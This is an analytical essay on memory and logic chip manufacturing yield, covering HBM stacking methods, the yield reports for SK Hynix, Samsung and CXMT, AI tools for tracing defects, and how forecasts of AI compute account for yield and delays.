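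A fault wastes more good parts the later the maker finds it. One bad layer in a finished 12-layer stack wastes 11 good memory dies and the base die. Once eight of these stacks are in a package, the same fault can waste 95 good memory dies and the processor, because the packaging plant can rarely remove a stack after the resin around it has set. Even if only one stack in 200 passes its final test with a fault that appears later, about 4% of eight-stack packages will contain a bad stack.

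### Two ways to bond the dies

Samsung and Micron have mainly used thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film. They cover the bumps on each die with a sheet of soft insulating film. A machine then presses the dies onto the stack one at a time with a heated head, so that the solder melts and the film flows into the gaps and hardens. The pressure keeps thin dies flat, but film trapped between a bump and its pad can block the connection, and too much pressure can crack the silicon.

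SK Hynix stacks all the dies first, then heats the stack in an oven to melt the solder in every layer. It then injects a liquid resin that fills the gaps and surrounds the stack. The industry calls this mass reflow with moulded underfill. The method takes less machine time per layer and involves less force, but the dies may bend in the oven, and the resin may leave air pockets in the narrow gaps. SK Hynix says its resin conducts heat about twice as well as the film. Better heat conduction matters more in taller stacks, because heat from the lower layers has to pass through all the layers above to reach the cooler.

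With either method, a camera can check the position of each die as the machine places it. Abandoning a stack as soon as a die is out of place wastes, on average, about half as many dies as finishing the stack. But a weak solder joint usually can't be detected until the electrical test at the end.

Memory makers are also developing hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly, without solder. It would allow more layers in the same height, but a particle between two dies can hold the pads apart over an area much larger than the particle.

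### SK Hynix's early lead

SK Hynix began volume production of 8-layer HBM3E in March 2024 and of the 12-layer version that September. It had used the same bonding method since HBM2E, an earlier generation, so it already had several years of experience with this kind of stack. In May 2024 its head of yield, Kwon Jae-soon, told the Financial Times that HBM3E yield was close to the target of 80%.

Reuters obtained a lower estimate, around 70%, in October 2026. If 80% of 8-layer stacks work, a 12-layer stack with the same success rate per layer has a yield of 72%, so the extra layers could explain the difference even if SK Hynix's process did not get worse. Neither figure came with a definition, so the two may also count different losses.

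SK Hynix has not published a yield for HBM4. 권 reported in July 2026 that observers thought the yield was approaching a stable level (*메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*).

### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia's approval

A memory maker can have a good yield and still be unable to sell to a particular customer. Yield is the share of stacks that pass the maker's own tests. The customer then runs its own qualification to decide whether those stacks are good enough for its product. It tests samples at its own speeds and temperatures, packages some with its accelerator, and stresses them for weeks to look for early failures.

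Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, before SK Hynix had one in production. In May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung disputed this and said testing was going smoothly. In January 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Samsung would have to "engineer a new design", though he was confident it could. Bloomberg reported that month that Nvidia had approved an 8-layer version. In September 2025, Korean media reported that Nvidia had approved the 12-layer version, about a year and a half after Samsung announced it.

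Few rounds of redesign fit into 18 months. Suppose new masks take 3 weeks, making and stacking new DRAM takes 26, and the customer needs 12 to package and test the samples. Each round then lasts 41 weeks, so two take slightly longer than 18 months. Customers normally also want to retest a product after a significant change to its design or process. A correction that raises yield can therefore take months to reach the stacks they buy, even when engineers already know it works.

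Approval also depends on the customer. AMD confirmed in June 2025 that its MI350 accelerators used Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E, three months before Nvidia reportedly approved it.

Qualification can also change the yield, because a stack runs only as fast as its slowest layer. Suppose the top speeds of individual dies average 11 gigabits per second on each wire, with a standard deviation of 0.8. About 93% of 12-layer stacks will be fast enough if the customer requires 9 gigabits per second, but only 26% will be if it requires 10. Makers can reduce this loss by sorting dies by speed before they stack them, but they need another use for the slower dies. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits per second, and Nvidia reportedly asked its suppliers for more than 10.

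### Samsung's faster ramp with HBM4

Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, ahead of its competitors. 第一财经's *三星电子HBM4近期良率据悉已达80%* (2026) put the yield at that time below 60%. In July, 권 reported that some in the industry thought it had reached about 70%. *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로* (강, 2026) and *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026) put it at or close to 80% by 10 August. The industry had not expected Samsung to reach 80% until around the end of the year. Samsung has not confirmed these press reports.

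The yield probably did not rise by ten points in the three weeks between the July and August reports. The reports' sources may have used older data or counted different losses. The change over six months is more informative. For a 12-layer stack, raising the yield from 60% to 80% means cutting the failure rate per layer by more than half, from 4.2% to 1.8%, which is slightly better than one good learning cycle in the earlier examples.

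Most of that improvement probably came from stacking and testing. HBM4 uses 1c, a new generation of Samsung's DRAM, and 권 reported that the DRAM's own yield had already passed 80% early in the year. That yield also suggests that the HBM4 figure counts only stacks built from dies that had passed their tests. If the figure included dies lost before stacking, a DRAM yield of 80% would mean that no dies were lost in stacking. With 80% at both stages, only 64% of the memory dies that Samsung makes for HBM4 would end up in a working stack.

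강 credited the quick improvement partly to cooperation between Samsung's departments. Samsung makes the memory dies, the base die and the finished stack itself, whereas SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC. When a stack fails, Samsung's engineers can compare test results from all three stages without getting data from another company. This fits what Hatch and Mowery found about fabs close to their development sites, but SK Hynix's long lead shows that a company can also do well with an outside supplier.

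Samsung's chief technology officer, Song Jai-hyuk, told staff on 30 June that the "reliability test yield" of the next version, HBM4E, had passed 70%, according to 许 in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*. HBM4E was still in development, and Samsung had sent customers the first samples only a month earlier. A yield from reliability tests on development samples is a poor guide to the yield of a production line. Before volume production, a Samsung product must also pass an internal review of yield, performance and manufacturing efficiency, separate from any customer's tests.

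### CXMT starts with low yield

CXMT has had to learn to make HBM with less experience and restricted access to equipment. Tom's Hardware reported on 1 September 2026 that CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E, and that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon were testing samples. On 28 October, Reuters reported that the company planned to start limited production within two months, even though only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E worked.

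The Japanese bank Nomura estimated on 3 December that CXMT's yield after final testing was about 25%, according to 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*. Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that CXMT had started volume production in November with a yield of about 40%. The two estimates may refer to different stages. Both would be correct if 40% of stacks survive assembly and 62% of those pass the final test.

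The table below converts the reported yields into a success rate per layer, assuming that every figure is for 12-layer stacks built from good dies. None of the reports confirms this assumption.

| Maker and product | Date | Reported yield | Implied success per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix HBM3E | October 2026 | About 70% | 97.1% |
| Samsung HBM4 | February 2026 | Below 60% | Below 95.8% |
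| Samsung HBM4 | August 2026 | About 80% | 98.2% |
| CXMT HBM3E (Reuters) | October 2026 | 20 to 30% | 87.4 to 90.5% |
| CXMT HBM3E (Morgan Stanley) | November 2026 | About 40% | 92.6% |
| CXMT HBM3E (Nomura) | December 2026 | About 25% | 89.1% |

CXMT's yield figures may make it look better than it is, because its stacks may not meet the same standard. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's stacks performed in tests more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. If CXMT accepts slower stacks than SK Hynix does, its yield would be lower by SK Hynix's standard. CXMT may also be making 8-layer stacks, in which case a 40% yield would mean a success rate of only 89% per layer.

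Some reports present CXMT's 40% HBM3E yield as a strong start. According to 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of only 10 to 20%. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, repeated this range from the same Chinese technology outlet, so the two articles do not confirm each other. For SK Hynix, the range is hard to reconcile with Kwon's statement that yield was close to 80% within about two months of the start of volume production, though it could come from development or a different stage of production.

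Morgan Stanley said CXMT was targeting a yield of 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. To go from 40% to 60%, CXMT would have to cut failures per layer by a little under half in about six months, a smaller reduction than Samsung reportedly achieved with HBM4. If it started from 25%, it would have to cut them by more than 60%.

A planned factory move could slow this down. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM was due in the middle of 2026 but slipped to the end of the year, so production probably started on other lines in November. When CXMT moves the work to Shanghai, its engineers may have to solve some of the same problems again, as often happened when the companies studied by Hatch and Mowery transferred a process.

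CXMT has also sent customers two versions to evaluate, a standard design and an update intended to raise yield, according to Popa. Customers can therefore start testing the update before CXMT has finished proving the standard design. If they approve only the standard design, CXMT will have to sell that lower-yielding version while it waits for them to approve the update.

### Why sell memory at 25% yield

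A 12-layer stack needs 12 good memory dies, so at a stack yield of 25%, CXMT uses 48 dies for each stack it can sell. At 70% it would use about 17. With the usual 3-gigabyte dies, the 48 hold 144 gigabytes, but the working stack has only 36. HBM would therefore have to sell for four times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue from the same number of dies. The break-even price is higher than that, because HBM dies are larger and stacking adds cost.

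That is a substantial sacrifice when ordinary DRAM is also scarce. Morgan Stanley estimated the global shortfall at about 17% in 2026 and 15% in 2027, 林 reported, so CXMT could easily sell ordinary DRAM made from the same wafers.

But Chinese accelerator makers have few other places to buy HBM. The United States tightened controls on exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Popa reports that Chinese companies have since turned to unofficial channels, where the memory can cost several times as much. In *20-30 % Yield*, Hüber considered a yield of 20 to 30% too low for economic production in normal conditions, but thought these prices could make up for it.

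The buyers can afford the higher price because a missing stack can hold up an entire accelerator. If an accelerator sells for $20,000 and needs four stacks, and each stack costs $1,000 more than it would from SK Hynix, the buyer pays an extra $4,000, or a fifth of the accelerator's price, but the alternative may be to leave finished logic dies in storage. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, so they could pass some of the cost on to customers.

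Like SMIC, CXMT gives its engineers more failures to study by starting production early. The DRAM makers that Appleyard and colleagues studied gained from entering early because prices were collapsing. HBM prices have stayed high, but CXMT would also lose valuable sales by waiting. The main danger is that it ships stacks with hidden faults, which would ruin finished accelerators.

Even if production goes to plan, CXMT will not end the shortage soon. Morgan Stanley expected China's output of HBM3E in 2027 to supply about 800,000 accelerators, less than a fifth of the AI chips that Chinese companies will ship that year. If that forecast assumes an average yield of 50%, a yield that stayed at 25% would cut the number to 400,000.

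## Whether AI can speed up yield learning

CXMT's engineers have to find out why most of their memory stacks fail, and software that searches factory records for causes could shorten that work. Chipmakers have used such software for decades. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, lists process diagnosis, yield improvement, early warning of machine failures and scheduling among the first uses of AI in fabs. By the late 1980s, some fabs had programs that made decisions with very little human help.

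Current tools help engineers decide where to look on a failed chip. In *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*, Cortez and Jothi describe a set of programs from Synopsys, the design-software company where Jothi works. A tester measures only the signals at a chip's pins, so the software works backwards from each wrong output to the places in the circuit that could have caused it. One failure can have hundreds of candidate locations. The software then compares many failed dies to rank the candidates, and a laboratory examines the most likely ones. The laboratory's findings go back into the software to improve later rankings.

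Comparing failure reports across dies helps separate the layout features that cause failures from those that don't. Suppose a chip contains 1,000 kinds of layout feature, and each of 40 failure reports lists 50 of them as possible causes. A harmless feature, one that causes no failures, appears in about 2 of the reports by chance. A feature that causes a quarter of the failures appears in 11 or 12, and there is about a 2% chance that even one harmless feature appears in 10 or more. This works for systematic defects but not for stray particles. Cortez and Jothi report that users found the main causes sooner and needed fewer rounds of investigation, but they give no figures.

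Newer research systems also draft explanations for defects. *SemiFA* (2026) describes one that retrieves the five past defects most similar to a new one, along with recent alarms and sensor readings from the manufacturing machine. A model that handles both images and text then uses this information to rank possible causes. For example, it could link a ring of defects to an alarm about drifting plasma power in an etching machine.

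### IBM's method for tracing bad wafers

It is harder to find which of several hundred earlier steps made a wafer bad. Wafers take different routes, because some go through a step twice and others wait longer or use a different machine. In *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at IBM using the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York. They also had each wafer's density of one type of defect, measured during the transistor stage.

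Each step first got a text label made from its machine, recipe, layer and similar details. The software turned each label into a list of numbers, with similar labels getting similar numbers, so a slightly altered recipe on the same machine counted as nearly the same step. This matters during a ramp, when engineers try many small variations and may have only one wafer for some of them.

The model then summarised a wafer's history by adding up its steps:

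zₖ = zₖ₋₁ + ψₖxₖ

Here xₖ is the list of numbers for step k, zₖ is the summary after that step, and ψₖ is a weight that grows with the logarithm of the time since the previous step. A function f predicts the defect density from the summary. The score for step k is the change in the prediction when the step is included:

αₖ = f(zₖ) − f(zₖ₋₁)

The scores add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, so engineers can plot how the predicted defects build up along the route. The correlation between predicted and measured defect density was 0.61, which means the model accounted for 37% of the variation (the correlation squared). The correlation was 0.52 when the model treated every label as unrelated to the others, and 0.27 when it ignored what the steps were. Extra data about the steps and a better prediction model raised the correlation to 0.87, or 76% of the variation.

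On one wafer with many defects, the largest jumps in the score came at unusually long waits for certain machines. These waits could plausibly have caused the defects, since a waiting wafer can oxidise or collect contamination. But the weight ψ makes large jumps at long waits more likely. With time in hours, a 99-hour wait has twice the weight of a 9-hour one, so a longer wait raises the score of any step that the model associates with defects.

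Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, identified another flaw in the first method. To score a step partway along a route, it in effect sets all later steps to zero, which has no physical meaning here. Wafers with close to the average number of defects got uninformative scores, and some steps got negative scores.

Their replacement scores each step by how much it raises the lowest defect density the wafer could still reach if every later step went as well as possible. A step that raises this density from 0.10 to 0.16 defects per cm² scores 0.06. Nobody can run the wafer through those ideal steps, so the model estimates the result from recorded wafers. It uses the Bellman equation, a rule from control theory under which the best result from any point equals the best result available after the best next step, so a step can never have a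 negative score.

Idé and Miyaguchi tested this on the same 787 wafers and reported a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the older method. However, they compared a neural network with a simple linear model, and the first study had already reached 0.87 by other means, so the better correlation does not show that the new attribution method is more accurate. The jumps again came at long waits, and the researchers "suspected" that one of these waits was the main cause.

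To confirm that waiting affects defects, engineers would have to split a lot, make half of it wait and compare the defects in the two halves. They could get the answer within weeks, because defects are measured well before the wafer is finished. Neither study reports such an experiment, or any time saved or yield gained. The data also cover only about 31 full lots, and wafers from one lot share most of their history, so there are few independent examples to learn from, and a more capable model would not change that.

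### Throughput, diagnosis time and cycle time

The most specific fab figures from 2026 are about machines. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, published in August, reports that several uses of AI typically raise equipment throughput by 3 to 5%. It also reports that automatic checks after a breakdown cut a machine's downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure. McKinsey names no fabs and describes no comparison group, but the two figures are consistent with each other. If a machine is down 10% of the time, cutting that by 30% raises its working time from 90% to 93%, a gain of 3.3%.

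Higher throughput does not necessarily make wafers move through a fab faster. Suppose every machine in a fab is busy 95% of the time and AI raises its capacity by 4%. If the fab starts 4% more wafers, the machines stay as busy as before and the queues hardly shrink. If it starts the same number, utilisation falls to about 91% and queues become about 44% shorter, according to Kingman's approximation. Queues took 29% of the cycle time in the Seagate records, so the total cycle time would fall by about 13%, from 12 weeks to 10.5. A fab with more orders than it can fill will probably choose to start more wafers.

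McKinsey gives no figure for cycle time or yield. In an article for the trade association SEMI, Bahadur and da Silva credit AI agents with improving cycle time and throughput by 10% or more. The agents adjusted routes, batch sizes and schedules in response to conditions in the fab. The article draws on case studies and on reports from vendors and early adopters, who have an incentive to report successes.

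The closest figure for diagnosis time is the time needed to approve a process change, which McKinsey says is usually 9 to 12 months. AI can cut that by up to 20%, or about two months, partly by using earlier changes to suggest how many lots to test and which measurements matter most. Approval takes much longer than the four weeks assumed for diagnosis and correction in the earlier examples because it includes several rounds of test wafers as well as analysis. Engineers can presumably change a process more freely before customers depend on it.

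### A Samsung engineer's estimate

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates how much AI could increase chip production. If AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, capacity for advanced chips would grow by an estimated 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. After three years, the world would have 8 to 11% more capacity than it would without such AI.

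The engineer's main reasons are physical:

- **Lithography machines.** ASML's suppliers need time to grind optics and build other precise parts. Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, and installing it in a fab brings the total to seven to nine.
- **Yield.** Leading fabs have usually needed one to two years of repeated wafer runs to raise yield on a new process. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only at high volume.
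- **Buildings.** Constructing a fab takes 18 to 38 months, of which better planning might save three to six.

Humanoid robots would add little, in the engineer's view, because machines already move and process the wafers, while people mainly do repairs.

The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the estimated 20 to 30% increase in the growth rate "ultimately a guess". The post does not show how to calculate that figure from the individual savings. The engineer also used Anthropic's Claude heavily for the research and writing.

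The post is inconsistent about ASML's output of EUV machines, giving it as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. The yearly figure is much closer, though still too high for 2025. The quarterly figure may include all types of lithography machine, since ASML sold 66 new ones in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2026). The correction makes EUV machines look scarcer, which supports the engineer's argument.

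But ASML can increase its output. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If EUV machines are the only limit on advanced chips, and new ones add 14% to the world's stock this year, two increases of 30% would raise that growth to 16% next year and 18% the year after. Ordinary investment could therefore produce as much acceleration as the engineer expects from AI. The 14% baseline may now be too low. It comes from a mid-2025 forecast by SEMI, which expected capacity at 7 nanometres and below to rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028.

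The estimate also leaves out most of what yield learning contributes, because SEMI counts wafers, not working chips. If AI helped a fab raise an accelerator's yield from 60% to 80%, the fab would make a third more accelerators without adding capacity.

### The limit on a faster cycle

The 16-week learning cycle used earlier has 12 weeks in the fab and four for testing, diagnosis and correction. If AI reduced those four weeks to nothing, the cycle would still take 12 weeks, so it would be 1.33 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the cycle becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

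S = 1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

Even 1.33 is an optimistic estimate, because some of the four weeks is physical work, such as testing dies, cutting chips open and making new masks. The last column of the table shows the result if half of the time outside the fab is digital work and AI makes that half ten times as fast.

| Time in the fab | Time outside the fab | Speed-up if the time outside falls to zero | Speed-up if only digital work is 10 times as fast |
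|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days (Rapidus's target) | 4 weeks | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 20 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 2.00 | 1.29 |

Faster analysis helps most in a fab that already moves wafers quickly or whose engineers take a long time to find faults. AI scheduling could also shorten the time wafers spend in the fab. If that time fell from 12 weeks to 10.5, the upper limit in the second row would rise from 1.33 to 1.52.

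### Fewer cycles

This calculation holds the number of cycles constant, but AI might reduce that number. In the earlier example, a team that removed 30% of the remaining defects per cycle needed five cycles to cut the defect density by 80%, and a team that removed half needed three. Instant diagnosis would save the slower team 20 weeks, while removing half the remaining defects per cycle would save it 32 weeks.

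One way AI could speed up yield learning is by helping engineers choose better experiments. A fab can run only a few experimental lots a week, so which ideas the engineers test matters much more than how many AI can produce. They can also test several changes at once. With 24 wafers, they can try all eight combinations of three changes on three wafers each, and still compare 12 wafers that have a given change with 12 that don't. Statisticians have used such designs for a century. The difficulty is picking the three changes from hundreds of possible ones, and a model trained on past experiments could help.

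AI could also reduce the number of wafers each experiment needs. If a model could predict 76% of the variation between wafers from their histories, engineers could subtract the predicted part and detect the same gain with about a quarter as many wafers. IBM's correlation of 0.87 corresponds to that share, but it applies to wafers with many different histories. Wafers in a split lot have nearly the same history, so the model would probably explain much less of the variation between them.

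Engineers could use simulation to rule out bad ideas before testing them on wafers. Bahadur and da Silva report that users of "digital twins", continuously updated computer models of machines or whole fabs, say they have shortened their ramps by running thousands of simulated experiments. The Samsung engineer doubts that anyone can simulate yield accurately, because too many steps interact in ways nobody fully understands, but would change their mind if AI managed it.

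A simulation can be useful with much less accuracy than that. Suppose one in four proposed corrections would work. If a simulation rejects two-thirds of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones, the success rate of the remaining experiments rises from 25% to 47%. However, a simulation cannot help with a cause missing from its model, such as the foreign polymer in TSMC's photoresist.

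Detecting faults earlier would shorten the cycle itself. If the electrical test after the first metal layer comes halfway through the process, engineers can learn about some transistor faults after 6 weeks instead of 12. Diagnosis and correction take another 4 weeks, so the cycle takes 10 weeks and is 1.6 times as fast. If diagnosis and correction were instant, it would be 2.7 times as fast. AI could extend early detection to more faults by learning which early measurements predict dead dies. However, the sensors may not have recorded any sign of a fault, in which case no analysis of their data can find it.

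The 1.33-fold limit therefore applies only to the gain from faster analysis after the wafers come out. Running fewer cycles, and running them earlier, could plausibly double the speed of a ramp, but none of these sources documents a ramp that needed fewer cycles because of AI. So far, there is evidence only that AI speeds up repairs, slightly raises throughput and produces better lists of suspected causes of defects.

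### Faster design meets slower manufacture

AI is speeding up chip design more than chip manufacture. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a Synopsys claim that AI made one design and checking task up to 50 times faster, and a Cadence example in which a checking loop fell from five weeks to under a day. Both companies sell the software, and neither figure covers a whole chip project.

Wang divided such a project into five stages and applied the same kind of formula. The shares and speed-ups below are Wang's central scenario for about 2027 to 2031. They are hypothetical inputs chosen to show how the arithmetic works.

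| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speed-up | Time left, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 15% | 4.00 | 3.8% |
| Checking and debugging the design | 35% | 2.00 | 17.5% |
| Layout and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
| Manufacture and assembly | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the chip | 10% | 1.20 | 8.3% |
| Extra record-keeping | none | none | 3.0% |

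The project takes 68% of its original time, making it 1.47 times as fast, and manufacture grows from 20% of the schedule to 29%. In Wang's most optimistic scenario, design is eight times as fast but the whole project is only twice as fast, and manufacture takes up 36% of the shortened schedule. Developing a reusable block of circuitry, which needs no factory before other designers can use it, is 1.83 times as fast in the central scenario.

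Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported computing some mask patterns 40 to 60 times faster, Wang notes, but this does not move wafers through the fab any faster. Wang cites 2021 industry figures for fab time of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

Wang thinks the largest gain may come from avoiding repeat trips through the fab. The expected delivery time is the time for a successful first attempt plus, for each kind of failure, its probability times the delay it causes. Respondents to a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites reported that only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. If each of the other 86% lost the 26 weeks that a complete new set of masks took in the earlier example, the average delay across all projects would be about 22 weeks. Halving the failure rate would save about 11 weeks, almost as much as skipping a 12-week trip through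 the fab. Many failures need only a few new masks, so the real saving would be smaller.

Most such failures are design errors rather than yield problems, but Blackwell's mask change shows that the two can overlap. If software had predicted how the upper wiring and solder bumps would behave in a warping package, Nvidia could have corrected them before making the first wafers.

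## How forecasts of AI compute treat yield

If AI tools prevented a redesign or shortened a production ramp, a company could sell its accelerator sooner. The resulting gain in AI compute, the total processing power of the world's accelerators, would depend on what else is in short supply. Some forecasters of AI compute give yield a term in a formula, others include it in a general allowance for difficulty, and others leave it out.

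### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI estimates how much of three inputs Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used for their accelerators in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The inputs are logic wafers from the 3- and 5-nanometre processes, CoWoS packaging and HBM. The companies do not publish how many accelerators they make, so Epoch AI infers the number from their revenue and inventories. It then works backwards to the inputs:

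logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM = accelerators × memory per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

For an accelerator with two logic dies, the first formula counts pairs of dies. Epoch AI assumes a die yield of 50 to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end. It assumes a packaging yield of 95 to 99% for the older CoWoS-S and somewhat less for the CoWoS-L used in Blackwell. These ranges come from analysts, press reports and public specifications, so Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with different values to show how uncertain the results are.

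Suppose a company wants a million accelerators, each with two H100-sized dies and 192 gigabytes of memory. A logic wafer holds 36 pairs of these dies, and a packaging wafer might hold 16 packages.

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Logic wafers | Packaging wafers | HBM (million gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 41,800 | 65,800 | 202 |
| 50% | 95% | 58,500 | 65,800 | 202 |
| 70% | 80% | 49,600 | 78,100 | 240 |

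When packaging yield falls from 95% to 80%, the company needs about 19% more logic wafers, memory and packaging (0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19), because a failed package wastes the logic dies and memory inside it. When die yield falls from 70% to 50%, it needs 40% more logic wafers but no extra packaging or memory.

The same formulas, turned around, give the number of accelerators that a fixed supply can produce:

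N = p × min(W·d·y, K·m, H/h)

Here p is packaging yield and y is die yield. W is the supply of logic wafers, each with room for d accelerators' worth of dies. K is the supply of packaging wafers, each with room for m packages, and H/h is the supply of memory divided by the amount each accelerator needs. Better packaging yield always raises output, but better die yield raises it only if logic wafers are the scarcest of the three supplies.

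The formulas have no term for the yield of the memory stacks themselves. Epoch AI measures HBM by the dollar value of memory makers' sales, which exclude defective units. If Samsung makes more working stacks from the same DRAM, the model shows the same kind of increase in HBM supply as it would if Samsung had opened a new factory.

Epoch AI also assumes that an accelerator's logic wafers were finished 10 weeks before it was sold, and that packaging, which uses the memory, began 8 weeks before. In a 13-week quarter, the 10-week lag places about 77% of the logic wafers in the quarter before the sale. The lag excludes the months that wafers spend in the fab, so a correction to an early fabrication step takes much longer to reach customers.

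### Why low die yield mattered little in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic capacity. Packaging was tightest at the start of the year, when they used 99% of CoWoS capacity, and eased as TSMC expanded. HBM supply tightened, with the four designers' share rising from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

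A designer with poor die yield could make up for it by buying more logic wafers. If the average die yield was 70%, a fall to 50% would have raised the four designers' share of advanced wafers from 10% to 14%. Even at a yield of 20%, they would have needed only 35%. The extra wafers would also have added little to the total cost of components. The four designers spent an estimated $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic and $31.5 billion on HBM. The fall in yield from 70% to 50% would have required 40% more logic wafers, adding $2.8 billion, or about 5%, to their component spending.

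Other customers may have been using these wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. A designer could get more only if TSMC had unused capacity or other customers gave up some of their wafers.

The 10% estimate does not depend much on the choice of lag. In March 2026, an earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis put the share at about 12%. It assumed a 16-week lag for logic and so compared the designers' use with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The later version implies a supply of about 3.8 million. Both percentages correspond to roughly 400,000 wafers.

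### Logic wafers became scarce in 2026

Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, when the surplus may already have been disappearing. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said that its wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to a summary in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's gross margin rose to 66.2%, partly because it was using more of its capacity (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

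郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that TSMC's C.C. Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand in October. Customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

One likely reason is that accelerators are moving to newer processes. In 2025, the four designers used about 400,000 wafers from the 3- and 5-nanometre processes. If they needed 1.65 times as many in 2026, all at 3 nanometres, they would need the equivalent of about 45% of the 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world made in 2025. The real share is probably lower, because Blackwell still uses the older process and TSMC has added 3-nanometre capacity. But a designer who needs 40% more wafers to make up for poor yield can no longer count on getting them.

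TSMC also has less phone business to displace than its history might suggest. Smartphone chips brought in 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 68% for high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, server processors and network chips.

When logic wafers are the scarcest input, accelerator output rises in proportion to die yield. Raising yield from 60% to 70% gives 17% more accelerators from the same wafers, if there is enough packaging and memory. Packaging yield seems less of a worry, at least by TSMC's account. In October, Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area of the largest printable die with very good yield, according to 华尔街见闻's transcript. There is no public estimate of the accelerator designers' share of logic wafers in late 2026, so it is unclear how often logic is now the scarcest of the three inputs.

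### A constant delay does not slow growth

A production problem can postpone an increase in compute without changing how fast compute grows afterwards. If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀·gᵗ

If everything arrives d years late, compute at any date is g^(−d) times what it would have been. The growth rate is still g.

Total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, but growth has slowed. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the processing power of accelerators sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold (Epoch AI).

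If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a constant three-month delay leaves it about 20% lower at any date, or 24% lower if it triples every year. Nvidia's Blackwell ramp slipped by about three months, but only that newest product was late, and the company's older accelerators filled much of the gap.

A delay that keeps getting longer does reduce the growth rate. If the delay lengthens by e years every year, the annual growth factor falls from g to g^(1−e). Each case in the table starts with a three-month delay.

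| Change in the delay | Growth per year | Shortfall at the start | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50-fold | 20% | 20% |
| One month longer each year | 2.32-fold | 20% | 46% |
| Three months longer each year | 1.99-fold | 20% | 75% |

A steady slowdown in yield learning would thus be much more serious than one bad ramp. Intel's 10-nanometre process was repeatedly delayed. TSMC, which makes most of the world's accelerators, shows no clear sign of such a slowdown, since the company says yield is improving faster for N2 than it did for N3.

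Delays also accumulate if engineers cannot start on the next generation until they finish the current one. Suppose new generations normally come two years apart and each does 1.8 times as much work per unit of silicon. If every ramp takes three months longer and pushes back the next generation, the interval becomes 27 months. Growth from better chips then falls from 1.34-fold to 1.30-fold a year, and total growth falls from 2.5-fold to about 2.4-fold. The effect is small because the rest of the growth comes from making more chips. Companies also usually develop successive generations in parallel, which reduces the effect further.

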